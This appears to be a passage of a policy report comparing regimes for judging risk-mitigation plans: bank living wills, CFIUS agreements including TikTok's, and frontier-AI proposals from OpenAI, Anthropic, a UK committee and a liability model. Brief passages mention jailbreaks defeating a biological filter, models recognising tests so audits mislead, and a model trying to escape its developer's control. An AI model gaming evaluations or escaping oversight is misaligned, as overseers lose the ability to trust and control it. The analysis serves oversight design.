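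A related data problem from Citigroup's 2021 plan remains open. Under the rule, the agencies may upgrade a shortcoming to a deficiency if the next plan does not resolve it, but they have let this one continue through two more plans. They expect the bank to fix it only after addressing the weaknesses identified in a 2020 Federal Reserve enforcement order.

### What happened when banks failed in 2023

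Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, followed within days by Signature Bank and later that spring by First Republic. These failures did not test the plans described above. SVB had about $200 billion in assets, below the usual $250 billion threshold. It had filed a different kind of plan, which the FDIC has required from individual banks since 2012. These plans are meant to help the agency prepare to take over a failed bank (FDIC, 2024). They do not set out a bankruptcy for the parent company.

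The bank-level plans did not get a fair test either. According to the FDIC's account, reproduced by FR Tracker, SVB and First Republic had filed plans only a few months before they failed, and the agency had not finished reviewing them or given feedback. Signature had never filed one. The FDIC also lacked information it needed to find buyers for SVB and Signature quickly.

Credit Suisse is the only case in which a regulator had approved a bank's plan and then had to decide whether to use it. The Swiss regulator described the bank's emergency plans as "effective and ready to implement" a year before the bank collapsed in March 2023. When it collapsed, the authorities instead arranged a takeover by UBS, with government support.

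| Bank | Plan before the crisis | Had a regulator judged it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVB | Bank-level plan | No | FDIC ran a temporary bank, protected all deposits and sold much of the business |
| Signature | None | No | Authorities protected all deposits |
| First Republic | Bank-level plan | No | FDIC arranged a sale to a single buyer |
| Credit Suisse | Swiss emergency plan | Yes, favourably | Authorities arranged a takeover instead |
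| Eight largest US banks | Dodd-Frank plans | Yes, repeatedly | None has failed |

Zhang concludes that officials were too frightened to try an unproven method in a panic. They could not tell at first whether SVB's trouble was isolated. SVB was unusual because more than 90% of its deposits were above the insured limit and over 40% of its assets were in a class of bonds that were losing value as interest rates rose. But rising rates had hurt every bank's bonds, and depositors soon began to leave other banks too. The government protected SVB's uninsured depositors, at an estimated cost of $20 billion to the FDIC's insurance fund, and offered emergency loans to the whole banking sector. Zhang argues that living wills are designed for a single bank's failure, not for a panic that spreads.

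The argument is more convincing for Credit Suisse than for SVB. One option in SVB's plan was to sell the bank to a single buyer, and the FDIC's sale to First-Citizens Bank was broadly similar. The authorities went beyond the plan by protecting uninsured depositors. In the Credit Suisse case, the authorities clearly preferred another solution to a plan they had praised, though that does not prove the plan would have failed. Zhang recommends extending the system to somewhat smaller banks, so that officials can practise when a mistake would do less damage.

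### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDIC has drawn a different lesson from 2023. Sanneh's *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (2026) reports that Hill, now the agency's chair, wants quick access to operational data instead of long narratives. The agency had already eased the bank-level requirements for plans filed from July 2025, and RegReport's *Resolution planning requirements eased in 2025 will be proposed as permanent* (2025) reports that it was also reviewing the overlap with the Dodd-Frank plans.

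On June 25, 2026, the FDIC proposed to cut the information in bank-level plans by more than half and lengthen the time between filings, according to S&P Global. *US FDIC proposes easing of bank resolution plan requirements* (Roland, 2026) reports that the asset threshold would rise from $50 billion to $100 billion, which would still cover a bank of SVB's size. A separate proposal, described by KPMG, would let large banks reduce their insurance fees by choosing to meet certain readiness standards.

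The focus on data fits what went wrong in 2023, when the FDIC did not have enough information for buyers. But KPMG also notes that the agency has excused every bank from filing in October 2026 and in 2027 while it finishes the new rule. If a bank fails during that gap, the FDIC may again lack current information. In *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering*, Bautzer (2026) found both support for the cuts and lingering concerns.

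The Dodd-Frank rule has not changed, but recent reviews have been favourable to banks. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve and FDIC found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans from the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones (*Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking*, 2026). In September, they saw "significant uncertainty" in American Express's plan but did not find a deficiency (Sanneh, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*, 2026). The plans may have improved after more than a decade of criticism, or the agencies may have become more lenient. The wording of the test fits either explanation, and outsiders cannot check the plans.

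### What the public can see

Each plan has a public section and a confidential one. The public section summarizes the bank's main businesses, finances, foreign operations and, "at a high level", its resolution strategy. The estimates and detailed procedures that determine whether the strategy would work are mostly confidential. The Government Accountability Office warned in 2016 that this secrecy could "undermine public and market confidence in resolution plans", according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*.

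There are good reasons to keep parts of a resolution plan secret. If depositors knew the exact level of losses at which a bank intended to file for bankruptcy, they might withdraw their money as losses approached that level and cause the failure. But a plan should also reassure people that the bank can fail safely, and they have little reason to believe a plan they cannot read.

The agencies partly make up for this by publishing their feedback letters, so the public knows which test Citigroup failed, why the agencies disagreed and what the bank had to do next. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would reveal less about AI developers, because the public would not see a verifier's opinion on a developer's response to criticism. An AI regulator could keep a developer's security measures confidential and still publish its own verdict and reasons.

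### Planning for a rare AI catastrophe

The banks' timetable would be too slow for AI. If the developer in the earlier example submitted its plan on March 1 and released its model on April 1, it might not receive feedback until the following March. Its revised plan would be due at the end of May, 14 months after the release. Repeated feedback helped banks because they change slowly enough that a criticism still applies when the next plan is due. Feedback on AI plans would have to come within weeks, or address features that persist from one model to the next, such as how the developer secures its weights.

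Surprise exercises like the one Citigroup failed are easier to apply to AI developers. A regulator could tell a developer without warning that a new jailbreak defeats its biological filter, then measure how long the company takes to find the affected accounts and restrict access. This would test the company's ability to respond before a catastrophe happens. It would reveal less about the total risk, which is much harder to check than a bank's accounts.

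The limits on Wells Fargo also suggest a penalty more severe than a fine but less severe than a recall. A regulator could let a developer keep selling its current model but forbid it to release a more capable one until it fixed its plan. Existing customers would keep their service, but the penalty would be unsuitable if the current model was itself dangerous.

Requiring two agencies to agree has drawbacks, but a second opinion might have exposed the weak points in the Commerce Department's case for restricting Anthropic's models in June. The bank rule does more than add a second opinion, because the milder finding prevails whenever the agencies disagree. Congress could instead let the stricter finding stand briefly while a third official settles the dispute, which would limit both the danger from a weak plan and the harm from a mistaken objection.

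A developer's plan could also share the weakness Zhang identifies in living wills. It would probably be written for trouble at only one company, but a new way around safeguards might work on several companies' models at once. The developers might then all depend on the same few outside experts and government testers, so plans that each looked adequate could fail at the same time. A regulator could check for this by running the same exercise at several companies on the same day.

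## Mitigation agreements in US foreign investment reviews

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (the Committee), a group of nine departments and White House offices chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment in US businesses. If a foreign buyer's purchase of a US business threatens national security, the Committee can address the threat with a contract, usually called a national security agreement. The government usually proposes the terms, and the company must accept them, bargain or give up the deal, whereas oil companies, drug makers and banks write their own risk plans and send them to a regulator.

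### From risk analysis to a signed agreement

Companies notify the Committee (CFIUS) of their deals voluntarily, except in certain cases where the law requires it. They have good reason to notify because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", which means the government normally cannot reopen the deal unless a company made a material misstatement or materially broke its agreement. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 describes most of the following process.

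1. Officials analyse the risk. They consider the threat from the buyer, the weaknesses in the US business that it could exploit, and the consequences if it did. They have 45 days for a first review and can take 45 more for an investigation.
2. If they find a risk that other laws do not adequately address, they propose terms to the companies.
3. The companies reply. Under a rule that took effect in December 2024, they normally have three business days to give a substantive answer, though they can ask for longer.
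4. The two sides sign. By statute, the Committee may do this only if it determines that the agreement resolves the national security concern. It must consider whether the terms are likely to work and whether officials can verify and enforce them.
5. If no terms would be adequate, or the companies refuse them, the companies can abandon the deal or the Committee can refer it to the President. The President has 15 days to decide whether to suspend or prohibit it and must announce the decision publicly.

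The sufficiency test in the fourth step puts unusual weight on verification. A measure that would work if the company complied can fail the test if nobody could detect a breach. But the statute sets no limit on residual risk, and officials decide case by case what counts as a concern.

Reviews can run past the deadlines because the clock restarts when a company withdraws its notice (a full filing) and refiles it. In 2025, companies withdrew 61 notices, mostly because they wanted more time to consider the proposed terms after learning that officials saw a risk. They refiled 51 of these. They abandoned seven deals because the Committee either could find no adequate terms or proposed terms the companies would not accept, and three for commercial reasons.

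Agreements signed in 2025 included limits on who could see sensitive technology, requirements to keep certain equipment in the United States, and directors or security officers whom the government had to approve. Some companies had to notify officials before moving their data and could go ahead only if officials did not object.

### Monitoring and penalties

At least two agencies, one of them the Treasury, monitor each new agreement. They receive regular reports, inspect sites and talk to security staff and outside monitors. They can require third-party audits. The table combines the Committee's figures for 2025 with those for 2024 in Thompson Hine's *Treasury Releases Annual CFIUS Report* (2025), Cleary Trade Watch's *CFIUS Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2025) and Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026).

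| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement | 16 (about 8%) | 15 (about 7%) |
| Notices with any mitigation measure, including temporary ones | 25 (12%) | 25 (12%) |
| Deals abandoned over mitigation | 4 | 7 |
| Agreements and conditions monitored at the end of the year | 242 | 234 |
| Agreements and conditions ended during the year | 25 | 23 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |

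The last row gives reason to worry about relying on supervision. Even if no company was visited twice, officials inspected at most about one in six of the arrangements they were monitoring in 2025, compared with about one in three the year before. Gaps in government funding paused deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total and probably account for part of the drop.

Penalties are rare. The Committee issued a record five in 2024, four of them for breaching mitigation terms, according to Debevoise's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report in Context* (2025). The largest, $60 million, was against T-Mobile US, which is mostly owned by Germany's Deutsche Telekom and had signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 in order to merge with its rival Sprint. Between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly,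 which delayed the Committee's investigation. The company attributed the failures to technical problems during the merger.

The T-Mobile fine was 60 times the highest penalty for a single violation under California's frontier AI law. But it came about three years after the breaches ended, and the Committee depended partly on T-Mobile to report them. The 2025 annual report mentions no penalty for breaking an agreement and says that many breaches do not lead to one.

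### TikTok's proposed agreement

The law requires the Committee to keep companies' information confidential, so outsiders rarely learn how a negotiation went. The negotiation with the video platform TikTok is an exception because lawsuits made much of the record public. *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, recounts the talks in detail.

In 2019, the Committee began asking about ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, an app with many American users. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has major operations in China, and the Committee feared that the Chinese government could use the company to collect Americans' data or secretly influence what they watched. In August 2020, the Committee concluded that TikTok could not sufficiently reduce these risks and referred the case to President Trump, who ordered ByteDance to sell the assets that supported TikTok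 in the United States. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case at both sides' request so that they could look for an alternative.

The two sides held at least 14 meetings or calls over the next two years, by TikTok's count. TikTok gave nine written presentations and answered questions in 15 email exchanges. It submitted its last proposal in August 2022. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I* (2024) contains a redacted version of that proposal, about 100 pages long.

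TikTok proposed to put its US operations under a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, whose key managers the government would approve. The software company Oracle would act as a trusted third party. The table lists the main measures and the government's objections, as the appeals court summarised them.

| Measure | What TikTok proposed | Why officials found it insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subsidiary | It would control US users' data and run the platform independently of ByteDance | Its staff might give in to pressure from ByteDance or China |
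| Data storage | Oracle would store US users' personal data; ByteDance could see it only under limited protocols | Public data and some other categories could still go to ByteDance, which might get around the anonymisation |
| Source code inspection | Oracle would inspect all the code, finishing a first review in 180 days | Oracle might miss something, and China could also exert influence through commercial features that would not show up in the code |
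| Shutdown power | Government could temporarily stop the platform if TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data | Officials could not act on their own assessment of a threat, and might not detect a breach |

The draft agreement with TikTok would also have let the Justice and Defense Departments block changes to the company's content moderation rules and inspect its servers with little or no notice, according to ETCentric's *Plans for TikTok Containment Would Give Feds Broad Power*, which summarises a copy obtained by Forbes. Reason's *U.S. Emulates Communist China in New TikTok Draft Agreement* criticised this as the kind of control that the United States objects to in China. Some defenders of free speech found the draft too intrusive, although security officials considered it too weak.

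### Why the government rejected it

TikTok waited more than six months for a decision. On March 6, 2023, officials told the company that the draft agreement was inadequate and that the only workable solution they had found was to sell the US business to a trusted buyer and move the source code and algorithm development out of China. David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, gives this account in a sworn statement in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume II* (2024).

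The most basic objection was that ByteDance would keep some control over TikTok and some access to Americans' data. Officials also doubted that they had the visibility and resources to monitor the agreement, or that ByteDance would obey it in good faith. Newman cited interviews in which people familiar with TikTok said its employees had sent restricted US user data through Lark, an internal messaging system that ran on servers in China.

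Christopher Simkins, an expert hired by TikTok's lawyers, replied that officials had confused the threat with the risk. He assumed that the threat from China was high but concluded that, if the company fully carried out the agreement, the controls would make exploiting TikTok difficult enough. The subsidiary would train and run the recommendation algorithm in Oracle's systems, without ByteDance's involvement, and the government would see more of TikTok's workings than of any other major social network's.

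Simkins was right to separate the two questions, because a regulator that treated every serious threat as impossible to mitigate could never sign an agreement in a serious case. But his conclusion depended on the company carrying out the agreement as written, which officials doubted, and he could not see the classified parts of the government's evidence. Officials, for their part, never publicly explained how much monitoring would have been enough, so TikTok and later companies could not learn what a better offer would contain.

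### How far the courts deferred

Congress passed a law in April 2024 that would ban TikTok starting January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, partly because the draft agreement would have met the government's concerns with less harm to speech. The courts therefore had to consider the draft agreement, although they were reviewing the law and not the Committee's decision to reject the agreement.

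On December 6, 2024, the D.C. Circuit upheld the law. The judges accepted that the draft would have reduced the risks to some extent. But they treated the adequacy of Oracle's code review, the subsidiary's independence and the shutdown power as matters of "judgment, not of fact". They wrote that overriding the government's judgment would be "wholly inappropriate" after officials had spent more than two years seeking an acceptable agreement. They added that the draft might have created a First Amendment problem of its own by involving the government in the daily operation of a major communications platform.

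The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the result without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. The justices applied a less demanding standard than the appeals court had, one that did not require the government to choose the option that restricted speech least. They gave "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions about what China might do, and noted the difficulty of monitoring data sharing between TikTok and ByteDance. The government had also filed classified material, but the justices relied only on public evidence. They stressed that their holding was narrow.

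In *SCOTUS failed to address whether Chinese access to TikTok data is real*, the law professor Erwin Chemerinsky objected that the ruling continued a long history of judges deferring to claims of national security. This matters for any regime based on negotiated safeguards, because a company has less bargaining power if it knows that a court will not examine whether its safeguards work. But both rulings involved a foreign adversary and a law that Congress had passed by large majorities, so an American AI developer disputing one agency's decision could reasonably hope for closer scrutiny.

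### How the dispute ended

TikTok briefly stopped operating in the United States when the ban took effect. President Trump then postponed enforcement repeatedly, for about a year in total, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days under certain conditions. In September 2025 he approved a plan for a sale. In January 2026, ByteDance transferred much of the US business to a joint venture with majority American ownership and kept a stake of just under 20%.

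Oracle became a leading investor in the venture and its security partner, responsible for storing US users' data and protecting the algorithm. The final arrangement kept several technical measures from the draft that officials had rejected, but changed who owned the company. The change in ownership addressed the problem of trust more directly than further code inspection could have. The venture still uses an algorithm that originated with ByteDance, so the software still needs to be checked.

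### The 2025 policy against open-ended agreements

On February 21, 2025, the White House issued the America First Investment Policy, which aims to end the use of open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from foreign-adversary countries such as China. The policy generally favours specific actions that a company can complete within a set time, rather than permanent compliance duties.

The annual figures have changed little since then. The Committee cleared about 14% of notices with mitigation agreements in 2022 and 15% in 2023, according to Dechert, but only 8% in 2024, before the policy existed. The share fell to 7% in 2025. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the lower figures partly to the funding gaps, though it finds them consistent with the policy. DLA Piper (2026) warns against reading them as a sign of laxer review, since some risks may be too fundamental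 or too hard to monitor for any agreement to resolve. The increase in deals abandoned over mitigation, from four to seven, fits that explanation, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend.

The terms adopted in 2025 still provided for lasting supervision through annual reports, independent audits and government-approved directors. In June 2025, the Trump administration allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel under an agreement that gave the government a "golden share", with a veto over decisions such as moving the company's headquarters. The veto is a continuing constraint rather than a task the company can complete, although the policy's promise about foreign adversaries did not apply because Japan is an ally.

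### What such agreements could offer AI

Suppose Congress created a similar committee for frontier AI and barred developers from releasing a model during its review. The developer in the earlier example notifies the committee of the biological weapons risk on March 1. The committee proposes that the developer release the model only to vetted laboratories, appoint a security officer whom the committee approves, and have an outside auditor try to break the filter every month. If the committee sends these terms on a Monday, the developer must answer by Thursday. If the talks fail and the developer never refiles, the President must decide by June 14.

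The terms would fit each model and developer, which is useful when two models with similar abilities have very different safeguards or customers. Officials could also act on classified information, for example by demanding stronger security for the developer's weights without revealing the intelligence behind the demand. The White House's dealings with AI developers in 2026 had some of this flexibility, but no statutory deadlines or standard for an acceptable agreement.

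Continuing supervision may be the most useful feature of these agreements. Some companies must notify officials before moving their data, and may proceed if officials do not object. This rule would suit AI better than the three-month wait for changes to an oil platform. A developer could give a few days' notice before weakening a filter or connecting a model to a new tool, and could make routine improvements without asking.

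For AI, the safe harbor that comes with clearance should lapse if new evidence undermines the original risk analysis, even if the developer has followed every term. A foreign buyer's identity may stay the same for years, but users can discover new abilities in a model after its release. A shutdown power should likewise cover newly discovered dangers in a system that complies with the rules. TikTok's version would not have done so, because it responded only to listed breaches.

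### What they would cost

Confidentiality protects trade secrets and intelligence, but it also prevents companies from learning from each other's cases. The Committee's annual report lists types of terms but doesn't link them to particular deals or give officials' reasons for finding them sufficient. An AI committee could avoid this problem by publishing its reasons, as the bank regulators do in their feedback letters.

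AI developers would also bargain from a weaker position than most foreign investors. An investor who dislikes the Committee's terms can buy something else, while a developer may have already spent billions of dollars on the model under review. Officials could use the delay caused by a review to obtain concessions unrelated to catastrophic risk, and the developer might agree rather than lose a quarter's revenue. Three business days would be enough time to accept a reporting duty but not to test a redesigned filter.

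Giving the President the final decision adds political risk. President Biden prohibited the U.S. Steel purchase in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it five months later under new terms. Trump ordered the sale of TikTok's US business in 2020 but kept the app running in 2025 after Congress had banned it. New terms or new facts can justify a reversal, but companies and the public need published reasons to tell a justified reversal from a political favour.

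Verification would be harder for AI than it was for TikTok. Oracle's engineers could read TikTok's source code, and TikTok said no code would run in the secure environment until Oracle had reviewed it. An auditor could confirm that a developer was running the approved version of a model, but could not tell from its weights how it would behave in every situation, and would have to rely on tests, which models can sometimes recognise.

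An AI committee applying the same statutory test could more easily accept terms that an inspector can check directly, such as who may use a model, where the developer stores the weights and how quickly it reports a breach. It would have much more trouble accepting a promise that a model will never try to escape its developer's control. For that risk, the committee might have to limit what the model can access or refuse to sign an agreement.

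## Who should decide whether a mitigation plan is sufficient

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI told Congress that government should test models and advise developers, but that developers should decide whether to release them. Anthropic told Congress that government should be able to block a dangerous model, though a bill it later drafted would require officials to persuade a judge first. A committee of British MPs wants government to decide and to answer to Parliament for its decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would let developers decide and make them pay for any catastrophe that follows.

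Judging whether a mitigation plan is sufficient involves two decisions that people in this debate often confuse. The first is a political choice about how much residual risk the public should have to bear, and engineers have no special authority over it. The second is a technical judgment about whether the plan keeps the risk below that level, which few legislators could make.

### OpenAI's blueprint: advice without a veto

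OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend mitigations, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

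Suppose CAISI tells the developer in the earlier example that its biological filter is too weak and recommends a release limited to vetted laboratories. The developer could publish that advice, explain why it disagrees and release the model to everyone on April 1. Customers and insurers would at least know about the disagreement, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not guarantee.

There is a reasonable case for this restraint. A new agency with a veto and few experts would either delay safe models or approve models it had barely examined. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on new duties gradually, as it acquires the staff and computing power for them. Leaving the decision with developers also makes it harder for them to blame government after an accident. OpenAI says liability law should not give developers "blanket safe harbors".

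The blueprint includes one commercial incentive. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. As worded, this rule would allow agencies to use a system even if it performed poorly in the evaluation.

The proposal fits poorly with OpenAI's own principles. The company writes that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms". But the proposal would only require developers to explain why their residual risks are "appropriately managed", and it sets no standard for what is appropriate. Government would not set the acceptable level of risk or decide whether a model met it.

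Khan (2026) also worries about timing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title. Congress could override state AI laws on the day it passed a bill, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests. OpenAI says the override should come with a comprehensive federal framework "in place", but this answers the objection only if "in place" means that the framework is working, not just enacted.

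### Anthropic's framework: several ways to block a model

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Under the framework, developers would assess their own models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of each developer's latest risk report. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that government should have more legal authority to "block or deter" deployments than current law or any bill then in Congress provided.

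The framework offers options for doing this instead of a single design. Under one option, an agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

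The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more models until it fixed the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court for these remedies and forbid it to act on "its own assessment of risk".

Under that last restriction, the agency could act against a weak filter only if the developer or the evaluator had already found the risk significant. If both missed a significant risk, officials who recognized it could do nothing unless they also found a fault in the evaluation process. The evaluator would effectively decide whether the plan was sufficient, and the agency would enforce that decision. Timing is another weakness, because the risk reports come only every six months and the framework does not clearly require the evaluator to finish before a particular release.

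### The draft bill that leaked in October

On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 37-page draft does not name the company and leaves some penalties and time limits blank. But Anthropic has acknowledged the draft, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes a statement that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic’s Advanced AI Framework".

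The draft is narrower than the framework in several ways, according to detailed accounts in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government could set standards for them, license them or rate them | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
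| Danger that justifies blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who orders the block | An agency or a court | A federal court in Washington, for an initial 45 days |
| Weight of the evaluator's finding | Enough for the agency to seek a remedy | The court decides "without deference" to the evaluator or to Commerce |
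| State laws | Congress overrides them only if federal law is at least as strong | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

In the imagined case, the evaluator discovers on March 1 that the model poses an imminent biological risk. It must tell Commerce within 72 hours, by March 4. Commerce then has to build its own case and petition the court, and the judge has to rule before April 1 to prevent the release. The developer's lawyers would know much more about the model than anyone on the government's side.

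Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected to how the judge would weigh the case. The draft would have the court consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but it does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

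Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it to leave states a role in setting evaluator standards and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the damage thresholds, which came from California law.

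Cimino promised only further discussion about blocking models. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the argument that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard", though not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. Cimino compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz answered that officials can obtain a temporary workplace order without first notifying the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. On this view, government should stop the model before arguing the case in court.

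Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on timing, since a 45-day pause is easier to undo than a catastrophe. But Anthropic had good reason to worry about hasty orders. In June, Commerce had forced two of the company's models offline with 90 minutes' notice and no written explanation of the defect. A law could allow an immediate temporary order and still require officials to justify it to a judge within days.

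### The House of Commons committee

Britain has a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law that makes developers cooperate with it. On November 18, 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in British law and recommended filling them all. Among these gaps, the law has no definition of acceptable harm, no requirement for evidence of safety before release, and no powers to restrict or halt a model.

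The committee, whose members come from three parties, concluded that decisions about acceptable risk and the necessary safeguards "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and public testers disagree about whether a model is safe. OpenAI's blueprint would make such disagreements public, but it would not resolve them either.

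If Parliament defined acceptable risk beforehand, an agency could compare a plan with a known limit, and a developer could contest the agency's evidence without guessing what the agency wanted. But a measurable limit is hard to write. If Parliament required only that risks be "acceptable", officials would still have to make the political decision.

A British power to stop a model would also have limited reach. The committee observes that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, and that anyone can keep using an open-weight model after its developer withdraws it. Ministers had made no commitment before the report. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" in a September letter to the committee's chair.

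### Strict liability after a catastrophe

A legislature could instead let developers judge their own plans and make them pay if they judge wrongly. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists whether to prevent harms or respond to them as one of seven design factors that recur throughout AI policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises model legislation that relies on the prospect of a response after harm to influence how developers behave beforehand.

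Under its proposal, a developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by its frontier model, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. A developer could not avoid liability by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly. If it released a model's weights, it would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving modified versions. Contracts that shifted the cost to smaller companies would be void.

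The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Under its rule, a court would ask whether the model caused the harm, not whether the safeguards had seemed sufficient, which largely avoids the question of who judges a plan. No agency would need to understand the model before its release, and the developer, which understands it best, would have a reason to find its weaknesses.

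That reason weakens as the possible catastrophe grows. Suppose the developer of the earlier model, which had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, is worth $200 billion. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $200 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. A safeguard that halves the chance of catastrophe would reduce the public's expected harm by $5 billion and the developer's expected loss by $1 billion. If the safeguard costs $3 billion, the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

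Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but the institute itself says that a single failure could exceed what any insurer can absorb. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, treat insurance as a complement to clear liability law, not a replacement. Strict liability is therefore most useful for disasters that a developer could pay for, such as a cyberattack causing $2 billion in damage. For larger disasters, someone has to be able to intervene before the harm occurs.

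### Comparing the five possible judges

| Who decides | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Accountability | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows its own model best | None | Immediate | Fines, lawsuits and reputation | Its own secrets, but little government intelligence |
| Private verifier | Good if it can hire and keep specialists | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Days or weeks with full access | To its client and any licensing body | The developer's secrets, under a confidentiality agreement |
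| Agency | Depends on pay and staffing | Fairly good towards industry, weaker towards the White House | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months | To elected leaders and the courts | Company secrets and intelligence, if the law provides access |
| Court | Relies on expert witnesses | Strong | Days for an urgent order, often years for a full case | Public reasons and appeals | Whatever the parties file, under seal if necessary |
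| Legislature | Weak on individual models | Elected, but open to lobbying | Months or years | To voters | Limited, mainly through closed hearings |

A legislature is best placed to set the acceptable level of risk, because voters can remove its members, but it is far too slow to judge each model. Courts are independent but have little technical expertise, so they are better suited to checking whether an official applied the rules fairly than to making the first judgment about a biological filter. Under Anthropic's draft, courts would roughly be making that first judgment.

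That leaves the agency or the verifier to judge individual plans. An agency can use classified intelligence, and the developer cannot replace the agency. Both advantages depend on whether the agency can understand the evidence and process it in time.

### What developers know that officials do not

A developer has watched its model through months of training and knows which tests it ran and which it abandoned, while officials see only what the developer sends them. OpenAI responds that government has its own knowledge, including classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons. Khan agrees but notes that a good evaluation also requires access to the model, up-to-date methods and people who know how to use them, and that companies have most of these. Sharing classified information with evaluators would require security clearances and interagency agreements that do not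 yet exist in usable form.

OpenAI wants CAISI to be able to hire quickly, pay competitively and bring in industry experts temporarily. These measures would help, but they also increase the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. An engineer who expects to return to a developer next year may hesitate to reject its plan. OpenAI also wants CAISI to work with developers on how to measure recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development. A developer that helps write the test can steer it towards things its models do well.

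Khan warns that if an agency can revise its rules at any time, whoever understands the technology best will always have a chance to shape them. The usual American safeguard is to make an agency publish a proposed rule, take comments from anyone and explain its final choice. This slows the agency but lets outside researchers object. Congress could also require officials to wait before joining a company whose plans they had judged, though a long wait would deter some of the people CAISI most needs.

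### Competition among verifiers

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that, under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Letting a developer choose its evaluator could help a weak plan pass even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a plan is weak, and each of five evaluators would independently spot the problem 80% of the time. A randomly assigned evaluator would miss it 20% of the time. But if the developer could consult all five and hire the one most favourable to it, it would find at least one who missed the problem about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

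Anthropic's June framework calls the same danger "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. An industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depended on a single client. According to Hashim, the draft bill contains no standards or licensing for evaluators. Licensing, as in the FRONTIER Act, would exclude unqualified evaluators but would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed one.

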